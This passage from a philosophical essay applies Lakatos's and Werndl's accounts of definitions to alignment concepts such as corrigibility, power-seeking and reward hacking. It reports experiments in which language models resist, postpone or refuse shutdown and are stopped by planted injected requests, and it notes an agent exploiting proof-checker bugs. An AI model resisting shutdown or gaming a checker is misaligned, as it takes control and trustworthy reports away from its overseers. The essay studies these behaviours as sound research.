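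Carnap replied that ordinary language is like a pocketknife, useful for many jobs but too crude for some. A bacteriologist who needs very thin slices uses a microtome instead, and nobody accuses him of evading the problem of how to use a pocketknife. Patrick Maher pointed out that the bacteriologist's problem isn't about the pocketknife, whereas Strawson's philosopher wants to understand the ordinary concept.

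To find out whether the theorems changed the subject, we can ask what puzzle people started with and whether the new definition still produces it. For corrigibility, the puzzle was that an agent that pursues a goal competently seems bound to resist being stopped, though we would expect to be able to build a machine that lets us turn it off. Thornley's definition drops most of the 2015 list but keeps this puzzle. His theorem also shows which assumption to question, namely that the agent must prefer either being shut down or carrying on. This is easy to assume because most goals do give an agent such a preference. Thornley has therefore changed the subject for someone who wants to know how to retrain the chatbot, but not for someone who started with this puzzle.

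The theorems about heavy tails do well by Strawson's standard. The puzzle of how a test can be a good guide to job candidates in general but a bad guide to those with the highest scores comes from mistakenly assuming that a higher score is always better evidence of quality. The assumption is tempting because it is true when errors follow a bell curve, the kind most people learn about first. The theorems don't help with Goodhart's bankers, because the model includes nobody who reacts to being measured.

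Omohundro's puzzle was why a robot whose only goal is to play chess would resist being switched off, and why it would be dangerous to people. The theorems about POWER help explain the resistance but explain little about the danger, which is essentially Thorstad's charge of "premise shifting". Whether the subject has changed therefore depends on which question you started with, and two people can reasonably give different answers about the same theorem.

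Maher defended explication by arguing that a proof about the new concept can support a conclusion about the old one by analogy. If the two concepts have agreed in other cases, that is a reason to expect them to agree in this one too. Trying to state a claim exactly also often reveals that it was ambiguous, and you can translate the proof back into ordinary words to see whether it still convinces you.

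All three considerations apply here. The work on the off-switch game showed that "a rational human" was ambiguous. Agreement in other cases is harder to establish, because there are few real agents to check. The proof of the theorem about two doors translates well into ordinary words. For every goal that favours the door with fewer rooms, swapping some of the rewards gives a similar goal that favours the other door. This wording makes the argument easy to follow, along with Thorstad's objection that the second goal might be much less likely.

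Pinder adds that an argument by analogy works only if you keep both the old concept and the new one, because someone who has given up the old concept can no longer draw conclusions about it. Pinder calls replacing the old concept full explication, and introducing a new concept alongside it partial explication. Physicists can easily keep the two concepts apart because one is called "warm" and the other "temperature", but in alignment research the old and new concepts usually have the same name.

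### Keeping the old name

In *Dreams of AI alignment* (2024), Turner warned that familiar words bring unargued conclusions into technical work. The essay quotes an old memo in which the AI researcher Drew McDermott complained about programmers calling a program's main loop "UNDERSTAND". McDermott suggested that they call it "G0034" and then try to convince somebody that it understood anything. Turner's list of suspect terms includes "reward", "optimal", "agents" and "power-seeking". Three of these are central to Turner's own theorems, and two are in the title of the 2021 paper. Turner estimated that such "word games" had wasted about 3,000 hours of his time, and claimed that much of the argument for expecting AI accidents depends on them.

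One commenter replied that it is better to police arguments than language. The commenter said that people who say "expectation" in a technical discussion nearly always mean a weighted average, and that correcting them because the word suggests an inner life would be tiresome. If a misleading word leads to a bad argument, a critic should be able to show the mistake by replacing the word with a neutral description. Turner answered that misleading language is evidence of confusion, though not proof. The confusion that worried Turner had shown up in conversation, where people made the mistakes their words suggested.

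The commenter's test works well on the theorem about final states. The paper's title says that optimal policies tend to seek power. A neutral version would be that, for most reward functions, an agent maximising its average reward ends up in the larger of two sets of final states or cycles. You can still conclude from this that the agent will tend to avoid a single "off" state if it has several other places to stay, but you would not be tempted to conclude that it will take control of humanity.

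The test doesn't always end the argument. In the same discussion, a commenter defended an argument about the goals of trained AI systems by saying it would still hold if you replaced "reward" with "thing that resulted in reinforcement". Turner thought that singling out particular goals was harder to justify without the word. Another commenter described keeping two meanings in mind when somebody uses such a word, the one the speaker probably intends and the commenter's own. The commenter said this takes too much working memory to do when tired, and suggested asking for a concrete example instead.

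The commenters' rule is better for judging an argument, because a bad name doesn't make a proof invalid. Turner's warning is more useful for choosing a name, because readers who know only a paper's title can't replace its words with neutral ones. But neutral names are hard to establish, as Turner found with "robust instrumentality".

A different remedy is to use more names. The essay *Conceptual Engineering*, on the internet forum LessWrong, discusses the word "sound", which covers both waves in the air and the experience of hearing them, so people can argue about whether a tree makes a sound when it falls in an empty forest. The essay recommends giving the two things separate names rather than declaring that sound is really waves, because a meaning that suits one field causes trouble when people treat it as the true one. Carey and Everitt gave separate names to obedience, shutdown instructability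 and two other properties. Researchers who use "corrigible" simply for an agent that lets people switch it off are instead picking one meaning for the word, like a physicist who says that sound is really waves.

A distinction that Tanswell takes from the philosopher Sally Haslanger describes the risk well. A manifest concept is the one people think they are using, and an operative concept is the one their practice follows. In the off-switch game, the manifest concept of a rational human is the everyday one, and the operative concept is a human who never approves a harmful action. As long as nobody distinguishes the two, the assumption that the human is rational looks much more modest than it is.

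### What a checked proof certifies

More researchers now write their proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step. This removes nearly all doubt about whether the conclusion follows from the definitions, but the computer doesn't check whether the definitions are right.

An example from alignment is *From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025), which contains a Lean proof of a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. According to the theorem, an agent whose preferences among gambles meet certain consistency conditions ranks gambles as if by the expected value of some utility function. The paper presents the proof as "a rigorous foundation for AI alignment" and offers a formal statement of what it means for an AI system to have aligned preferences.

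Lean can verify that the utility function represents the preferences, but not that an agent with those preferences should be called aligned. A cleaning robot that consistently prefers knocking over plants meets the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions, and so does one that consistently prefers a clean kitchen.

The conditions may even exclude some agents that alignment researchers want. One of them, completeness, requires the agent either to prefer one of any two options or to value them equally. Thornley's proposed agent has no preference between runs of different lengths. For example, it has no preference between a short run with one coin and a long run with one coin, or between that short run and a long run with two coins. If "no preference" meant "equally good", the two long runs would also be equally good. But the agent prefers the long run with two coins, so it violates completeness.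 A definition of alignment that included these conditions would rule out Thornley's agent whether or not it allowed people to shut it down.

Translating ordinary mathematics into Lean carries a similar risk of changing its meaning. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives three plausible translations of the theorem that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. One is faithful, and another is unfaithful but still provable, so proving a translation doesn't show that it is faithful. In a pilot study of graduate-level analysis, 19 percent of an AI system's translations changed the meaning in some way.

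*AI-Assisted Auto-formalization for Trustworthy Scientific Computing* (2026) includes instructions warning an AI system that a proof can succeed even when the formal statement is "semantically wrong, vacuous, or trivially true". Among other tricks, they forbid putting the conclusion into a definition. Alpha's suggestion that Delta define polyhedra by Euler's formula was the same trick. Nayebi's impossibility result comes close to it, because the definition of tampering already guarantees that tampering increases reward, so a computer would rightly accept a proof that a reward-maximiser tampers whenever it can.

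*AIProver* (2026) deals with the problem by having an AI system match each clause of the English theorem to the part of the Lean statement that expresses it, then look for anything in the Lean statement that has no basis in the English. This is sensible for a theorem about continuous functions, because the English version is already exact. The 2015 list is not exact, so although a checker could report that Thornley's definition omits the repair of safety measures, people would have to decide whether the omission matters.

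The check on the inference isn't perfect either. According to *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026), Lean's developers recently fixed several bugs that could have let false proofs through, and an OpenAI agent had used one of them to derive a contradiction in two different ways. Updating Lean can fix such bugs, but it can't fix a poor definition of alignment.

### Was the idea clear before the theorem?

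Proving a theorem about an old idea isn't enough to infer that the people who had the idea knew what they meant. Alpha drew this inference wrongly in Lakatos's classroom when discussing the cylinder, by crediting the proof with an assumption that nobody had thought of. The inference is even weaker when there are several theorems. If five definitions of corrigibility disagree about particular agents, they can't all be what Soares and colleagues had in mind. A theorist who is free to choose the definitions can also find a theorem loosely related to almost any idea, even a muddled one.

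The opposite inference is also unsafe. Euclid had no definition that settled what a polyhedron was, but he wasn't confused about cubes. Wentworth notes that the one-time pad, an encryption method, was obviously secure long before anyone could prove it. People had also used markets and reputations to get decent nails made, without a theory of either. But Wentworth adds that people without such theories repeatedly got encryption and markets badly wrong, and often couldn't tell in advance which parts mattered.

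Better evidence of earlier clarity would be a judgement about a hard case, made before the definition existed and supported by later work. Soares and colleagues made one in 2015, when they argued that uncertainty about whether to give people opiates or stimulants would not make an agent accept correction. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues published the off-switch theorem in 2016, and in 2017 Carey's robot with the wrong sign ignored a shutdown command for much the same reason. Soares and colleagues had no definition of corrigibility, but they understood it well enough to see where a promising solution would fail.

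The record for power-seeking is weaker. Nothing Omohundro and Bostrom had written ruled out the counterexample with the dead end, and the missing condition came from the proof. For Goodhart's law, the theorems settled a dispute that the informal version couldn't. Some people thought that optimising a measure always ends badly, and others thought that it was harmless if the measure was good enough. In the model with independent errors, either side can be right, depending on how common very large errors are. People on both sides could accept that this answers their original question.

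There is also a way to test a definition against people's judgements directly. Pinder describes an experiment in which Jonah Schupbach showed people balls drawn from one of two urns and asked how well each urn would explain the results. He compared their answers with several formulas for explanatory power. The one that came closest on average was

ℰ(e, h) = [P(h | e) − P(h | ¬e)] / [P(h | e) + P(h | ¬e)]

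where h is the explanation and e is the evidence. A similar study could describe the agent with the mechanical arm, the flattering chatbot and the agent that chooses at random, and ask researchers which of them are corrigible. It would have worked best before 2015, because researchers who have since learned one of the formal definitions may simply apply it.

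## When is a changed concept an improvement?

A definition of corrigibility could match every researcher's judgement about every example and still lead to no useful theorem. Mathematicians learned a great deal by using the concept "simple polyhedron", even though it departs from what people had meant by "polyhedron". Agreement with earlier judgements therefore can't be the only test of a new concept, and Lakatos relied on other standards.

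### Lakatos's standards

Lakatos gave no formal test of improvement, but in his dialogue three things count in a new concept's favour: the theorem covers more cases, its proof goes deeper, or the concept is useful in other proofs.

Coverage matters because lemma-incorporation tends to reduce it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that lemma-incorporation, taken too far, would leave only the empty statement that Eulerian polyhedra are Eulerian.

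Depth is harder to define. *Lakatosian and Euclidean populations* (De Benedetto, 2023) describes Lakatos's view that mathematicians can recover lost content by guessing a deeper theorem that the old counterexamples no longer contradict. Zeta's formula for polyhedra glued together is such a theorem, since it holds for the picture frame. But the pupil Rho remarks that a theorem can gain content without gaining depth, and the class has no rule for telling when this has happened.

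The third standard comes from a longer version of Lakatos's pattern, which *Lakatos as Dialectical Realist* (Corfield, 2009) quotes in full. After repairing one theorem, mathematicians look at the proofs of other theorems. If the new concept lies "at the crossroads of different proofs", it is probably of basic importance. Uniform convergence passed this test. *The Logic of Mathematical Discovery Vs. the Logical Structure of Mathematics* (Feferman, 1981) reports that Stokes found the concept independently and saw that other basic theorems needed it too, including some about exchanging limits and integrals.

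These standards help explain why Lakatos ranked lemma-incorporation above the other responses to a counterexample. Delta's monster-barring leaves the sentence "all polyhedra are Eulerian" unchanged, so readers can't tell from it that its meaning has changed. Beta's exception-barring restricts the theorem openly, but it doesn't require anyone to find the step of the proof that failed. Lemma-incorporation does require this, and the teacher describes the advantage as "Our method improves by proving". A condition found this way is also more likely to appear in other proofs, because it describes something a proof needs.

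Lakatos's teacher accepts that a mathematician may start by restricting a conjecture to safe cases and study the proof afterwards. He also warns that proofs improve conjectures mainly in young, growing theories and may leave those in mature theories unchanged. AI alignment theory is young enough to be a fair test of the method.

### Randomness in ergodic theory

Werndl (2009), in *Justifying Definitions in Mathematics*, tested Lakatos's account on ergodic theory, a twentieth-century subject that grew out of the physics of gases and studies how systems behave over very long periods. A system can follow exact laws and still behave as randomly as a tossed coin, and mathematicians define this kind of randomness in several ways. Werndl examined the reasons that research papers and textbooks gave for the main definitions and found that only one definition was proof-generated.

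Kolmogorov–Sinai entropy is the most information per step that you can get, on average, by repeating an observation with finitely many possible results. A fair coin tossed at every step gives 1 bit, and a fair die gives about 2.6. In the 1950s, mathematicians wanted to prove that two systems can look alike under spectral analysis, a standard method, without being equivalent. Coin tossing and die rolling look alike under this method, but equivalent systems must have the same entropy, so these two aren't equivalent. The proof also explains why the definition uses the highest figure over all possible observations. Werndl quotes a textbook author's remark that the entropy for one "naturally" chosen observation would have been useless for this problem.

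Entropy also has what Werndl calls a natural-world-justification, because it captures an informal idea that helps people describe or understand nature. Another example is weak mixing. Suppose that dye fills a fifth of a tank of water. If the water mixes thoroughly, then after a long time about a fifth of the water in any region will be dyed. In symbols,

μ(Tⁿ(A) ∩ B) → μ(A) × μ(B)

where μ gives a region's share of the tank, A is the region where the dye starts, Tⁿ(A) is where it has gone after n steps, and B is any region. Weak mixing allows exceptions at some times, provided that these become a vanishing share of all the times so far. It means that what happens now is nearly independent of almost everything that happened long enough ago. The weather may be hard to predict for this reason.

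Weak mixing has a second justification, which Werndl calls condition-justification. The definition is equivalent, in a natural way, to a condition mathematicians already cared about. A system is ergodic if you can't divide its states into two sizeable groups that it never moves between. In 1932 the mathematician Eberhard Hopf asked which systems remain ergodic when you run two copies side by side, and the answer was exactly the weakly mixing ones.

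Hopf's condition excludes some ergodic systems, such as a dial whose hand turns through the same irrational fraction of a circle at every step. The dial is ergodic because, in the long run, its hand lands equally often in arcs of equal length. But two copies of the dial always keep the same angle between their hands, so a pair that starts with a small angle never reaches a large one. The pair isn't ergodic, so the dial isn't weakly mixing.

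Werndl's remaining kind is redundancy-justification, which means dropping a requirement that the others already guarantee. Donald Ornstein wanted to define continuous-time Bernoulli systems, which are roughly those equivalent to rolling a die repeatedly. He first required the system to look like die rolling however often you sampled it, then proved that one sampling interval is enough, so the shorter definition covers the same systems. In Lakatos's classroom, Gamma similarly suspects that the class needn't add its lemma about the order of removing triangles as a condition, because every simple polyhedron already satisfies it.

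Different arguments can justify the same definition in different ways, as with entropy and weak mixing. A single argument usually provides only one kind of justification. The exception is when mathematicians want to prove an "if and only if" statement and the proof-generated definition is equivalent to the condition they care about. Uniform convergence doesn't fit this exception, because a sequence of continuous functions can have a continuous limit without converging uniformly.

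These kinds of reasons for adopting a definition are easy to confuse. Ornstein also redefined Bernoulli systems for discrete time, without mentioning sequences of die rolls. His version requires an observation whose results at different times are independent and whose full record determines everything about the system. Some philosophers have presented this definition as a direct description of randomness. Werndl replies that independence is a natural part of the idea of randomness, but nobody has explained why randomness should require such a detailed observation. Ornstein's definition requires one because it wouldn't match the old definition otherwise. These philosophers wrongly assumed that a definition mathematicians adopted for one reason must also capture an informal idea.

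Werndl concludes that Lakatos overlooked several reasonable ways of justifying a definition and the connections between them. She believes that most branches of mathematics contain all of these kinds of justification, though she bases this on her knowledge of the subject, not a survey. She does show that Lakatos could have found them close to his own examples. In measure theory, for instance, the usual definition of a sigma-algebra (the type of collection that measurable sets form) omits a clause about intersections because the other clauses imply it.

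### What else the method leaves out

Corfield (2002), in *Argumentation and the mathematical process*, argues that proofs and refutations account only for changes to a concept's definition and leave out more fundamental kinds of development. In 2009, on a blog where mathematicians had been discussing generalised notions of a smooth space, he wrote that describing those discussions as applications of Lakatos's method would not do them justice. He doubted that any short list of techniques could describe how good mathematics gets done.

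Several of Feferman's ten objections concern the same narrowness in Lakatos's account. Some concepts, such as those of linear algebra and group theory, became important because they organise many results, and they didn't arise from a faulty proof. Others hardly change. Feferman thinks the sequence 1, 2, 3, … has been perfectly clear throughout the history of number theory. Werndl reports Mary Leng's criticism that counterexamples may have driven older mathematics but don't drive twentieth-century mathematics.

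Feferman also notices that all of Lakatos's conjectures have the form "everything of kind A has property B". Many mathematical claims don't, and neither does the question Soares and colleagues asked about corrigibility, which was whether there is a utility function that meets all their requirements. The agent that builds an arm to press its own button shows that one proposed function fails, but it can't refute the claim that some function succeeds. The natural response is to try a different function rather than add a condition to a theorem. This is one reason the history of power-seeking resembles that of Euler's formula more than the history of corrigibility does.

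Feferman also complains that Lakatos never says what makes one proof better than another. Feferman himself thinks that mathematicians have informal standards for an adequate proof, which logic can explain, and that improvement means replacing an inadequate proof with an adequate one. This fits the theorem about finite sets of policies, whose original proof had a gap. It doesn't help with the off-switch game, where the proof was adequate from the start and critics attacked its assumptions.

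De Benedetto's response to such objections is to treat Lakatos's pattern as an ideal that concepts fit to different degrees. He compares a concept's history on three dimensions:

- variation, or how many versions of the concept people propose;
- competition, or how far those versions are attempts to solve the same problem;
- continuity, or whether similar versions are about equally useful.

The history of polyhedra scores high on all three. De Benedetto counts thirteen definitions in Lakatos's book, all of them answers to the problem of Euler's conjecture. The natural numbers score low on all three. Other cases have mixed scores, and he warns that the scores depend on how a historian describes each episode.

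By this measure corrigibility is a mixed case. It has plenty of variation but little competition, because Thornley, Nayebi and Thorstad were trying to prove different things. Continuity is also low, since slightly changing the definition of a rational human can mean the robot in the off-switch game no longer waits for her. De Benedetto expects such jumps in subjects with precise axioms, where a small change to one axiom can make a large difference. So we shouldn't expect definitions of corrigibility to improve steadily through small repairs, as definitions of a polyhedron sometimes did.

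### Predictions that come true

Lakatos later proposed a different standard for empirical science. He judged research programmes, which are sequences of theories that share a core of central claims. Newton's laws of motion and gravitation formed such a core. To predict anything about the night sky from these laws, scientists must add assumptions about where the planets are and how heavy they are. If a prediction fails, scientists may keep the core and change the assumptions.

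Lakatos called a research programme progressive if its new theories predict surprising facts and some of those predictions come true. For example, Edmond Halley used Newton's theory to predict the return of a comet, and the comet returned. A programme is degenerating if its predictions keep failing, or if its supporters only explain facts after they are known. A degenerating programme may recover later, so the verdict is never final.

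This test differs from the earlier standards because observation decides the result. A concept can appear in many deep and general proofs without predicting anything about the world. The test is also more tolerant of defending a claim against counterexamples. Delta looked foolish for defending Euler's conjecture against all of them, but Newton's followers were entitled to defend his laws, as long as their changes led to new discoveries.

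A theorem about power-seeking also needs extra assumptions, about which outcomes exist and which goals training is likely to produce, before anyone can use it to predict what a machine will do. Krakovna and Kramár changed one of these assumptions when they replaced the set of all goals with the set of goals compatible with an agent's training. Mathematics alone can't show whether that was progress in Lakatos's later sense. Of the three cases, Laidlaw and colleagues' work comes closest to a successful prediction. Their proof gave them a reason to expect their penalty to work better than the usual one, and in their experiments it generally did.

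### The three cases by these standards

Some of the theorems clearly came to cover more cases. Garber and colleagues' result about redundant observations includes the original off-switch game as the special case in which the human already knows everything the robot knows. Turner and Tadepalli extended the theorems about power-seeking to agents that aren't optimal. Skalse and colleagues' main theorem about rewards follows as a special case of the argument about imperfect world models.

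The shorter definitions of corrigibility are harder to assess. Thornley reduced the requirements to three, leaving out the one about successors. In Werndl's sense, a requirement is redundant only if the others guarantee it. The successor requirement was not redundant, because an agent could meet Thornley's three requirements and still build a successor that ignores shutdown commands. Leaving it out therefore changed which agents qualify as corrigible.

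Whether the shorter list is an improvement depends on the kind of theorem. Shortening the list strengthens a theorem that certain agents can't meet the requirements, but weakens a theorem that some agent can. Agents that can't meet three requirements also can't meet a longer list that includes them. The shorter list therefore suits Thornley's negative result, but someone who trains an agent to satisfy it has achieved less than Soares and colleagues asked for.

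Tarsney's argument about staying alive is the best candidate for a deep theorem in Lakatos's sense, and the Dreamland counterexample doesn't affect it. The argument is elementary, but a deep theorem in this sense needn't be difficult. However, it covers few real choices, because few add options without removing any.

A few concepts have also appeared in more than one proof. Nayebi used Carey and Everitt's conditions of vigilance and caution to restore a guarantee that corrigibility alone doesn't provide. Tarsney used relabelling, as Turner had, and other researchers have adapted Skalse and colleagues' definition of hackability. This is weaker evidence than the record of uniform convergence, because the alignment concepts mostly recur in later work on the same problem by people who had read the earlier papers.

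Some definitions that are alike by Lakatos's standards have different kinds of justification in Werndl's account. Turner introduced POWER to capture an informal idea, whereas shutdown instructability is proof-generated. Presenting shutdown instructability as an analysis of what "corrigible" always meant repeats the mistake that Werndl found in discussions of Bernoulli systems.

"Unhackable" has a different weakness. In the settings that Skalse and colleagues' main theorem covers, the only unhackable pairs are equivalent or trivial, so the term adds nothing. The result is worth knowing, but it counts against using the definition to tell safe proxies from dangerous ones.

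Laidlaw and colleagues' definition of a proxy comes closest to having two justifications, as entropy does. The correlation it requires suits both the proof and the ordinary use of the word. They therefore have a reason for this part of their definition of hacking that doesn't depend on the theorem, though the definition may still be wrong in some cases.

### Is mathematical fruitfulness enough?

The early history of ergodic theory suggests that a changed concept isn't necessarily an improvement just because a proof requires it. Physicists who studied gases had assumed that the average of a quantity over time equals its average over all possible states. In the early 1930s, John von Neumann and George Birkhoff proved that ergodicity guarantees this for almost all states. Ergodicity was exactly the concept the proof required, and a branch of mathematics grew up around it. Yet Werndl reports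 that the theory influenced the physics of gases less than people had expected, partly because they doubted that the relevant systems were ergodic and found it difficult to prove. The theory did become important in probability theory and in research on chaos.

Mathematicians can be content with that outcome. Zeta tells the class that a critical rationalist "is always prepared to abandon one's original problem" and replace it with another. Corfield agrees, and thinks we should celebrate such changes when there are good reasons for them. The company with the flattering chatbot is in a different position, because its chatbot will still lie to it during retraining if researchers exchange its problem for a more interesting one.

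Even so, there is a strong case that exposing hidden assumptions is progress in itself. Before the work on the off-switch game, a designer might have reasoned that a robot that is unsure what people want will let them switch it off. The theorem and the replies to it give that designer several things to check:

- Does the human judge well enough?
- Does she know what the robot knows?
- Does the robot hear her answer correctly?
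- Is the right goal among those that the robot considers possible?

These questions are worth asking even if nobody ever builds a robot like the one in the model, and even if accepting shutdown is only a small part of corrigibility. Researchers also found them using small invented examples, which is a much safer way to learn than through accidents. The teacher in Lakatos's dialogue defends his failed proof similarly, remarking that Columbus didn't reach India but discovered something quite interesting.

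The best argument on the other side is that a theorem can keep researchers working on the wrong concept. A definition that yields one theorem usually suggests others, because people can weaken an assumption, extend the result or tighten a bound. Researchers have limited time and reasonably prefer questions they can answer. A newcomer will find more mathematics to build on about shutdown buttons than about whether a machine would repair its own safety equipment, and may come to think of the button as the whole subject. Failed predictions tend to expose ordinary scientific mistakes, but a theorem about the wrong concept is still true, so proving more theorems will not expose the mistake. A developer could also certify the flattering chatbot as "corrigible" because it meets a formal definition, which might be worse than admitting that nobody knows how to test for corrigibility.

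This argument depends partly on what researchers would have done otherwise. If nobody had a promising way to formalise honesty or repair in 2015, work on the button may have taken little away from them. Whatever the alternatives were, the danger of false assurance arises whenever someone uses the formal concept to make a decision that depends on the informal one.

Exposing a claim's assumptions seems most valuable when the people who rely on the claim can check them. The theorems about the off-switch game and heavy-tailed errors meet this condition, because a designer can ask what the human knows or measure how often a reward model makes very large errors. The argument about misdirection applies more strongly to the theorems about POWER. Forecasts based on them depend on how likely different goals are, and someone could prove theorems about relabelled rewards for years without learning anything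 about those likelihoods.

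## Do the changed concepts fit the AI systems that exist?

Researchers can now give a capable AI system a job, tell it to shut down partway through, and count how often it complies. This experiment was impossible in 2015. The results depend heavily on what the researchers count as resisting, and their definitions differ from the ones in the theorems.

### A quiz with an off switch

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, of the nonprofit Palisade Research, gave thirteen language models a list of maths problems. Each model ran a command to get the next problem. Partway through, it learned that running the command again would start a script that shut it down. Thorstad reports that Schlatter and colleagues counted a model as resisting if it still answered later questions. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted 88 to 95 percent of the time.

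An instruction to comply with the shutdown reduced the rate of shutdown resistance to 0 percent for GPT-5 and 2 percent for o3, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 67 percent when the researchers added that it should shut down even if this interfered with its task, and to 2 percent when they told it that shutdown took priority over "literally any other instruction".

Palisade had published its first results in 2025. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda followed them up in Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, rebuilding the quiz for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and reading what the model wrote as it reasoned. They ran each version 1,000 times:

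| Version of the quiz | Gemini complied |
|---|---|
| No advance mention of shutdown | 7% |
| Gemini knows that a shutdown message may come and that it must comply | 84% |
| Gemini knows that shutdown takes precedence over everything else, and that it should keep running the command | 100% |
| The same, but Gemini also expects a newer model to replace it after its own deletion | 100% |
| The shutdown request comes only after Gemini has submitted its answers | 100% |

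Rajamanoharan and Nanda concluded that Gemini had been trying to finish the user's task and could not tell which of the user's two instructions mattered more. If it had valued survival for its own sake, the prospect of deletion should have made it resist. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time under the clearest instructions. This is good evidence, but only about three models in one quiz. Even a model that fails once in 1,000 runs on average will get through 1,000 runs without a failure more than a third of the time. Grok 4, which had been the hardest to persuade, was not among the three models.

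The figures from the two studies aren't comparable. Palisade counted only successful sabotage as a failure, while Google DeepMind's researchers counted anything other than running the command at once. A model that handed in its answers early and left the shutdown script alone would pass the first test and fail the second. Many of Gemini's failures were of this kind.

It is hard to say whether such a model meets Thornley's definition, which forbids trying to prevent the button from being pressed or to cause it to be pressed. In the quiz, the model has to press its own button. If it runs the command it causes the shutdown, and if it doesn't it prevents it, so whether it meets the definition depends on what it was trying to do. In Thornley's theorem, this follows from the agent's preferences, which are given, but the experimenters had only the model's actions and written reasoning to go on.

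In the off-switch game, uncertainty about what the human wants gives the robot a reason to accept shutdown. In the quiz, uncertainty about what the user wanted made Gemini less likely to comply, and removing that uncertainty made it comply every time. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the robot in the game always understands what "off" means and is unsure only whether its own plan is good, whereas Gemini was unsure what the order to shut down required of it. Gemini is more like Neth's assistant Rob, who may mishear Alice.

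Gemini also often expressed doubt that the shutdown was real. In 89 percent of the runs where it was warned in advance and failed to comply, it raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the challenge. A commenter still found it odd that a model would resist after such a warning, and compared this to hiding your pen during a maths quiz after being told to let anyone take it. One of the researchers replied that Gemini was more like someone in an escape room who hears that picking up the key will end the game early and naturally suspects another puzzle.

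### Narrow and general convergence

In the discussion of the Google DeepMind study, one of the researchers proposed distinguishing two kinds of instrumental convergence. In the "narrow" kind, a model avoids shutdown because shutdown would interrupt the task it has just received. In the "general" kind, training has left the model inclined to preserve itself whatever its task. The researcher thought the quiz showed only the narrow kind.

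Another commenter rejected the distinction, arguing that instrumental convergence was always the claim that many different goals give an agent the same reason to stay on, so a model that works this out afresh for every task is what the theory describes. The commenter also doubted that clearer instructions would help much in the long run, because an instruction about shutdown stops one unwanted behaviour but wouldn't prevent others, such as the model reporting its user to the government.

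The commenter is closer to Bostrom on this point, since Bostrom's thesis doesn't require an agent to keep the same goal from one day to the next. But the distinction matters in practice, because if a model gets its goals from instructions, its users can add another instruction that puts shutdown first. The researcher regarded such a model as a powerful and dangerous tool, and a model with lasting goals of its own as "a dangerous agent in its own right".

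Rajamanoharan and Nanda did not use Lakatos's terms, but their response could look like monster-barring, since they accepted that the models had dodged shutdown but denied that this was what people feared. However, Delta only changed a definition, whereas Rajamanoharan and Nanda based their distinction on an experiment. They changed the instructions and ran the quiz again, and if Gemini had kept resisting, the result would have counted against the distinction.

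The theorems don't make this distinction, because the agents in them have a single reward function from the start. When a user gives a language model both a task and an order to stop, the conflict is between two things the user wants. Another commenter suggested fine-tuning a model to have some drive of its own and then telling it to shut down, which would be closer to the situation Omohundro and Bostrom described.

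### Stopping in the middle of a job

Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, tested shutdown during ordinary programming work. Thornley is one of the authors. Their method has three steps:

1. Record an AI agent working on a task, or take an existing recording.
2. Cut the recording at a randomly chosen point.
3. Insert a request to shut down, show the result to a model as if it were the model's own work so far, and see what it does next.

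The model could stop, postpone the shutdown, refuse it, or ask for a check of the digital signature that showed whether the request came from the trusted operator. Postponing, refusing and carrying on with the task all counted as non-compliance. The researchers ran 63,000 tests, using seven models, three collections of tasks and six wordings of the request. The models failed to comply in 0.8 percent of tests on SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software), 3.6 percent on Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line jobs) and 1.4 percent on SWE-chat (recorded sessions with human developers).

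Some models did not always comply with signed requests. On SWE-chat, 61 percent of the non-compliant responses came after a check had confirmed that the request was genuine. In one case, the model Kimi K3 verified a scheduled shutdown but postponed it because its finished repair was still "unsubmitted". In another, it took a warning about its budget as a reason to hurry.

Their definition also covers some harmless behaviour. In 18.5 percent of the non-compliant responses on SWE-chat that they classified by reason, the model agreed to stop and asked for no delay, but chose the action for postponing. But a model passes if it replies that it will terminate, and the test does not show whether a running system would stay off.

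The reasons that models gave mostly concerned the task or the request's authenticity, such as that the task came first, that it was nearly finished or that the request looked suspicious. About half of the non-compliant responses on SWE-bench gave no reason. In all three collections, models resisted least when the request told them their task had been cancelled. Omohundro's reasoning would lead you to expect this, since a chess robot has no reason to stay on when there is no more chess to play. But a model's stated reason may not be its real one, as Biyani and colleagues acknowledge, and the requests also differed in other ways.

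Recorded work was used partly to make the tests look less like tests. Two other AI models judged how likely each transcript was to come from an evaluation. They gave the SWE-chat tests an average score of 0.79, about the same as the 0.81 they gave genuine transcripts from everyday use. The other two collections scored about 0.95 or higher.

### Orders from strangers

In the theorems, nobody asks who is pressing the button. Biyani and colleagues had to, because a coding agent reads files and web pages that anyone may have written, and an attacker can hide a request to shut down in one of them. They therefore ran two more tests without signatures. In one, the request arrived as plain text in the usual place. In the other, they planted it in data that the agent read as part of its work, where the right response was to ignore it. These are the results on Terminal-Bench 2:

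| Model | Didn't comply, signature available | Didn't comply, no signature | Stopped for a planted request |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |

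Without signatures, the models that obeyed real requests most often tended to be the easiest to stop with a planted one. Qwen ignored every planted request, but it also ignored nearly half of the real ones. Anyone who could add a line of text to a spreadsheet could probably switch Gemini off, yet a test that measured only obedience to real requests would rank it far above Fable 5.

The planted request is a counterexample to defining a shutdownable agent as one that stops when told to, and the response was to add the condition that the request must come from someone with authority. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already raised the same problem with their example of a toddler in a self-driving car. They let the car judge for itself when to obey, whereas the signature lets an agent defer completely to one person and ignore everyone else. No proof required the new condition, but it has something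 like what Werndl calls a natural-world-justification, because it describes a distinction people need when using these systems.

### What the tests leave out

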